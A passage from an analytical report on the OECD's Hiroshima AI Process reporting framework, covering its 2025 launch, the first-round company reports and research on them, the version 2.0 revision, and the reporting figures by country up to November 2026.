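The OECD launched the framework on Friday 7 February 2025, at an event it hosted with the French government. The programme included a demonstration of the platform and a roundtable with representatives of governments, industry, academia and civil society. (The platform's home page gives the date as 7 February 2024, which must be a misprint, since the pilot had not yet taken place.)

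France was involved as host of the AI Action Summit, an international meeting of governments, companies and researchers. Canada had taken over the G7 presidency from Italy. The launch came three days before the summit's main days, Monday 10 and Tuesday 11 February. Bogen and colleagues write that the launch took place "at" the summit, which is true only if the summit includes the events held in Paris in the preceding days.

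In its press release, the OECD named 13 companies that had pledged to complete the first round:

- seven from Japan: Fujitsu, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten and SoftBank
- six from the United States: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce

All 13 submitted the first report they had promised, as the list of submissions compiled by Bogen and colleagues confirms. They had not promised annual reports. The OECD asked for the first reports by 15 April 2025, a little over two months after the launch, and accepted later ones at any time.

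No European company was on the list, although the launch was in Paris and Italy had overseen most of the work. Six companies from the task force were also missing: Databricks, iGenius, Leonardo, Meta, Mistral AI and OpenText. The absences of Meta and Mistral AI mattered most, because both companies released model weights that other developers could download and adapt. Japan's strong representation is consistent with its government's long commitment to the process.

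### In what sense it was the first

The OECD called the framework the "first global framework" for companies to report on their efforts to make AI safe, secure and trustworthy. Companies had already made such promises in the White House and Seoul commitments, and had described how they were keeping them. On the day of the launch, OpenAI (2025) issued its own update on earlier commitments, covering matters such as access for outside safety researchers and the protection of unreleased model weights. The OECD's questions also cover much of this.

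OpenAI chose the format and content of its update itself, whereas under the new framework an intergovernmental body asked organisations in many countries the same questions and published the answers in one place. In this sense, the framework's claim to be first holds relative to the White House and Seoul commitments.

"Global" is harder to justify. The framework is open to organisations well beyond the G7, but the eligibility rules exclude developers based in China, including some of the most important outside the United States. The OECD also said that companies would be able to provide "comparable information" for the first time. Version 1.0 ensures only that they answer the same questions, and the answers can still be hard to compare, as the bug bounty example shows.

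## What the first reports showed and how the framework was revised

The OECD announced the first 19 reports on 24 April 2025. Twelve came from the 13 companies that had pledged in February to take part. Amazon, the thirteenth, did not publish its report until 31 October, more than six months after the date the OECD had asked for. The seven organisations that reported without a pledge included the Canadian telecoms company TELUS, the Israeli developer AI21 and a school in South Korea.

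By late November the total had reached 24 reports. Bogen and colleagues counted nine from Japanese organisations and seven from American ones. The other eight came from six countries, including two each from Canada and Germany. Eighteen of the organisations had at least 250 employees, three had between 50 and 249, and three had fewer than ten.

The six task force companies missing from the February pledges did not report in 2025 either. They included Meta and Mistral AI, which had both advised on the questions.

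### How researchers studied the first round

The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?*, published in September 2025, summarises 20 reports by theme. The OECD's website now describes the paper as an analysis of all 25 first-round reports, but five organisations, including Amazon, reported after it came out.

According to the OECD's summary of the findings, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they add safeguards. Most organisations told users when AI was involved, but only some of the larger ones were trying out watermarks and similar tools. Companies selling to consumers tended to publish documents about their models, while those selling to businesses disclosed information mainly through contracts.

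The paper is a useful catalogue of companies' statements about their practices, but it cannot establish whether those statements are true. The OECD's publicity sometimes presented them as fact. In its press release, the OECD (2025) wrote that leading developers were "taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure". The summary also describes investment in AI safety as growing. With no earlier round for comparison, any evidence of growth in the reports must come from the companies' own accounts.

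In April and May 2025, Ema and colleagues interviewed staff at 11 of the first 19 organisations to report, seven Japanese and four American, about their experience of reporting. The interviews took 30 to 45 minutes per company. Most interviewees had drafted their company's report, and they spoke anonymously and as individuals. All 11 were large companies. Anthropic and the smaller organisations did not take part, so the interviews provide little evidence of how a firm with a handful of staff coped with the form.

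Bogen and colleagues used a wider range of sources. They read all 24 reports, collected 110 survey responses and interviewed framework designers, staff of developers and deployers, and members of civil society groups. They deliberately included organisations that knew about the framework but had not reported. About half of the survey respondents had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail. Because the researchers recruited through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, that figure is weak evidence of awareness in the AI field as a whole.

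The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit, published their study in January 2026. It is the most critical of these studies, although Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which had all submitted reports, donate to Brookings, and one of the researchers, Joshua Meltzer, had moved to Amazon Web Services by the time of publication.

### Why the reports are hard to compare

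The reports range from 9 to 60 pages. Microsoft's is the longest and Anthropic's, at 10 pages, is one of the shortest, according to the table compiled by Bogen and colleagues. Half are 17 pages or fewer. Longer reports are not necessarily more relevant. The second-longest, at 43 pages, came from TELUS Digital, which marked several sections "not applicable" because it does not deploy advanced AI systems.

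The differences in scope matter more. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one focused on its models. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six as deployers, while the rest mixed the two roles or took another approach. A customer comparing two suppliers might therefore find that one describes its general testing policy and the other describes the tests it ran on a single product. About a third of the organisations used links heavily, and about a third answered some questions by referring to earlier answers. Ema and colleagues add that companies used common words such as "safety" and "quality" in different senses.

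One argument for open questions is that they let very different organisations take part. Some interviewees told Ema and colleagues that the vague definition of "advanced AI systems" was helpful because it accommodated work on, for example, small language models and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before answering.

A consultancy and a frontier laboratory should not be expected to give the same answers, but that does little to justify leaving them to guess what the OECD wants. The framework could ask respondents to state their role and name the systems they are describing without excluding any of them. Flexibility also did not always encourage participation. Bogen and colleagues heard that the time needed to decide what to include and how to present it could put companies off. Smaller firms were the least able to spare that time.

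### Unverified answers and internal benefits

Bogen and colleagues found most answers general and hard to verify, even the relatively detailed ones. Most organisations did not clearly separate practices already in place from those they were planning or piloting. They described red-teaming programmes and safety evaluations but rarely gave error rates or test scores, so readers could not judge how well the programmes worked.

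Some of the developers that face the closest public scrutiny and have the most staff to write a report gave less detail than smaller organisations. They referred readers to safety frameworks and other documents they had already published. Smaller organisations had fewer such documents and tended to answer directly, although some used the report partly as an advertisement.

Supporters of the framework point to the benefits of reporting inside a company. Many of the people Ema and colleagues interviewed valued the coordination between departments that reporting required, and several participants told the OECD that it had clarified roles and improved communication between technical, legal and executive teams. This is plausible, because to answer 39 questions about risk, a company has to find out who is responsible for each one, and it may find that some have no one responsible.

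The evidence for this benefit is thin. It comes largely from the people who prepared the reports, and none of the researchers measured a change in practice. Bogen and colleagues asked in their survey whether completing the framework had contributed to policy changes, but they do not say how many respondents answered yes. Some companies told Ema and colleagues that they had mainly reorganised information that was already public, which would have required little self-examination. Better coordination inside a company also does not help outsiders decide whether to believe its report.

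Bogen and colleagues recommend that organisations disclose whether anyone independent has audited parts of their report and, if so, who, when, and what the auditor found. They do not ask the OECD to audit companies. Disclosing this would take little effort, and readers could give audited passages more weight. Ema and colleagues preferred to leave external audits to mechanisms outside the framework.

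### Readers and rankings

Companies also disagreed about whom they were writing for. Ema and colleagues identified five audiences: international bodies, national policymakers, business customers and partners, the general public, and the company's own staff. These readers need different things. An engineer at a client company may want to know how a supplier tests its models, while a student applying for a job needs plain language.

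Ema and colleagues want each organisation to name its main audience at the start of its report, and advise against tailoring the questionnaire to different audiences. Bogen and colleagues also want the OECD to be clearer about who the reports are for, and suggest layered reports with an accessible summary and a technical annex. The two proposals are compatible, and neither would require companies to disclose anything new.

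Ranking was much more contentious. In Tokyo in June 2025, Ema and colleagues presented a sample ranking and a set of evaluation criteria to government officials, academics and most of their interviewees, and the ranking drew objections. The OECD later reported the same opposition, on the grounds that rankings could penalise honesty and deter organisations from taking part. Ema and colleagues themselves warn against crude scores, citing Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being useful once people aim for it.

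The objection is convincing for the first round. When one company describes a single model and another its whole business, a score would partly measure how each interpreted the questions. A company that admitted a weakness could also score lower than one that kept quiet. But the companies that objected were the ones that would be ranked, and a ban on comparison would remove much of the reward for good practice. Bogen and colleagues point out that companies gain little reputation from stronger practices if outsiders cannot see the difference. They suggest that readers should be able to filter reports by size and type of organisation, and that civil society groups could find a way to recognise good reports.

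Some participants want competition too. In a July 2026 post for the OECD, *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, Paula Goldman of Salesforce argued that public reports inspire "a race to the top". Companies can hardly compete on transparency unless readers can tell which is more transparent. The reports are public, so anyone can try to score them without the OECD's help.

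The official business lobby, Business at OECD, did not mention scoring or verification in its *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (2025), issued the day before the first deadline. It called the framework "a promising potential tool" and welcomed a common format that could make companies' measures easier to compare, but stressed that reporting was voluntary and at each organisation's discretion. Its main request was for rules that work together across jurisdictions.

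Regulation is also among companies' reasons for reporting. Some interviewees told Ema and colleagues that they hoped to influence new rules or show that they were ready for them. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, a comment for MLex, noted how often EU legislation informed the governance that companies described. Goldman argues that a common format could reduce costs for a bank that uses AI agents, because the bank could explain its safeguards once even though expectations differ in the EU, the United States and Singapore. So far this is mostly a hope, because a report does not count as compliance with any other framework. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, a post from September 2026, compares the revised questionnaire with EU instruments.

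### Why the OECD turned to smaller firms and deployers

By March 2026, the OECD was piloting a revision with organisations from seven countries. It launched version 2.0 on 28 May at a Tech7 event in Paris, alongside a meeting of the G7's digital ministers under the French presidency.

At the launch, the OECD said that the revision extended the framework beyond large model developers, especially to small and medium-sized enterprises. Bogen and colleagues had found that these firms were short of staff and often could not tell how their suppliers had built the models they used. Some specialised companies thought the framework was meant only for foundation model developers. First-round participants had asked for separate tracks for different roles.

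The OECD's deputy secretary-general, Yasushi Masaki, said that reporting by many kinds of organisation would help firms of all sizes adopt AI. Promoting adoption is a reasonable aim for an economic organisation, but it is different from monitoring a code written for developers of the most advanced systems. Bogen and colleagues had suggested a separate, lighter questionnaire for organisations that struggled with the main one, so that the OECD would not have to lower its expectations of everyone else. The OECD instead kept a single form and marked the questions it recommends for each role.

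### What changed in the questionnaire

The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* keeps the seven sections of version 1.0 but replaces many of the open questions with lists of boxes to tick. It deals with some of the criticisms better than others:

| Criticism | Change in version 2.0 | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations were unsure which role to write from | They say whether they are model developers, application developers, deployers or something else | They still do not have to name the systems they are describing |
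| Open answers were hard to compare | Tick-boxes cover most topics, usually with space for details | A tick does not show how widely or how well a company applies a practice |
| The form was long and repetitive | 31 numbered questions replace 39 lettered ones | There are more than 40 follow-ups, and some topics still come up twice |
| "Unreasonable risks" had no definition | Organisations explain how they set thresholds for such risks | Each organisation still sets its own |
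| Nobody checked the answers | None | The OECD still does not verify them |
| The intended readers were unclear | None | Organisations do not have to name an audience |

The most valuable addition is question 2A, on how an organisation decides to deploy a model or system. It covers who has the authority, what evidence they need, what caveats apply to the results, who signs off and which safeguards must be in place. Version 1.0 addressed this only indirectly. Companies still do not have to say whether a bad result has ever delayed a release. They can also easily skip one of the five requests, because all five share one answer box.

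The security questions are also more specific. Version 2.0 has separate lists of measures for policy, technical controls, protection of valuable assets such as model weights, and insider risk. A deployer can tick a box to say that its supplier handles these matters under contract.

Bug bounties are now one of several tick-box options under question 4, so anyone can count the organisations that offer them, as they could have done with the pilot draft. Question 4A asks for links or details, but not specifically for what a bounty covers, how much it pays or how many valid reports it has produced. Bug bounties are also an option under question 12.

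Some boxes are easy to tick. Question 15A asks what a company's public documentation includes "for any of your AI products", so a company can tick the box for red-teaming results if it has published them for only one product. Among the options for lawful use of training data are "non-consumptive use" and a "transformative data preparation process". Developers use these terms in American copyright disputes to argue that training on protected works is legal, so a company that ticks them is stating its legal position rather than describing a safeguard.

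The OECD also updated the questions. It now asks whether organisations develop or deploy AI agents, which can plan and use tools with some independence, and how they limit, monitor and interrupt those agents. Two other new questions, on multilingual testing and on publishing statistics about how people use AI, come from the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, a separate set of voluntary promises. Most questions have a field for tools and metrics, linked to an OECD-maintained catalogue. Organisations are asked which metrics they use, but not for their scores. The OECD also asks an optional question about how much staff time and money compliance takes, and the answers might eventually show whether the form has become less of a burden.

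### Who has used version 2.0

By 30 November 2026 the OECD's register contained 60 reports, 25 from 2025 and 35 from 2026. The OECD published 31 of the 2026 reports on 2 October.

| Country | Reports from 2025 | Reports from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| South Korea | 1 | 2 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 |
| India | 1 | 1 |
| Romania | 1 | 1 |
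| Luxembourg | 0 | 1 |
| Denmark | 1 | 0 |
| Israel | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 25 | 35 |

Almost all the growth came from France, which held the G7 presidency and hosted the launch. Japan, whose government started the Hiroshima process, had supplied the most reports in the first round. Companies therefore seem more likely to report when their own government encourages them, although the register cannot show why any particular organisation took part.

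Nineteen of the organisations that reported in 2026 were new, including the advertising company Criteo, the legal research firm Jus Mundi and RATP, which runs much of the public transport in Paris. The Canadian company Cohere is the only well-known developer of large general-purpose models among the nineteen. OpenText became the first of the six missing task force companies to report. The OECD has therefore attracted a wider range of organisations, but the newcomers add little information about the most capable models, which were the Code's original subject. The OECD has begun to analyse the new reports in a series of posts, starting with *Inside AI risk management* and continuing with *Governing agentic AI*.

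Pledges were a less reliable predictor of reporting in 2026 than in 2025. The OECD announced in May that more than 50 organisations had promised to report using version 2.0, but only about 20 of them had published a 2026 report by the end of November. Mistral AI had promised a report but not yet published one, and Meta had not promised or published one.

Sixteen of the 25 first-round organisations submitted a second report, counting what appears to be one from Google. The other nine had gone more than 12 months without a new report, which is long enough for the OECD to remove them from the brand page. Five of the nine (Amazon, SoftBank, Preferred Networks, ABEJA and KYP.ai) had pledged in May to report again.
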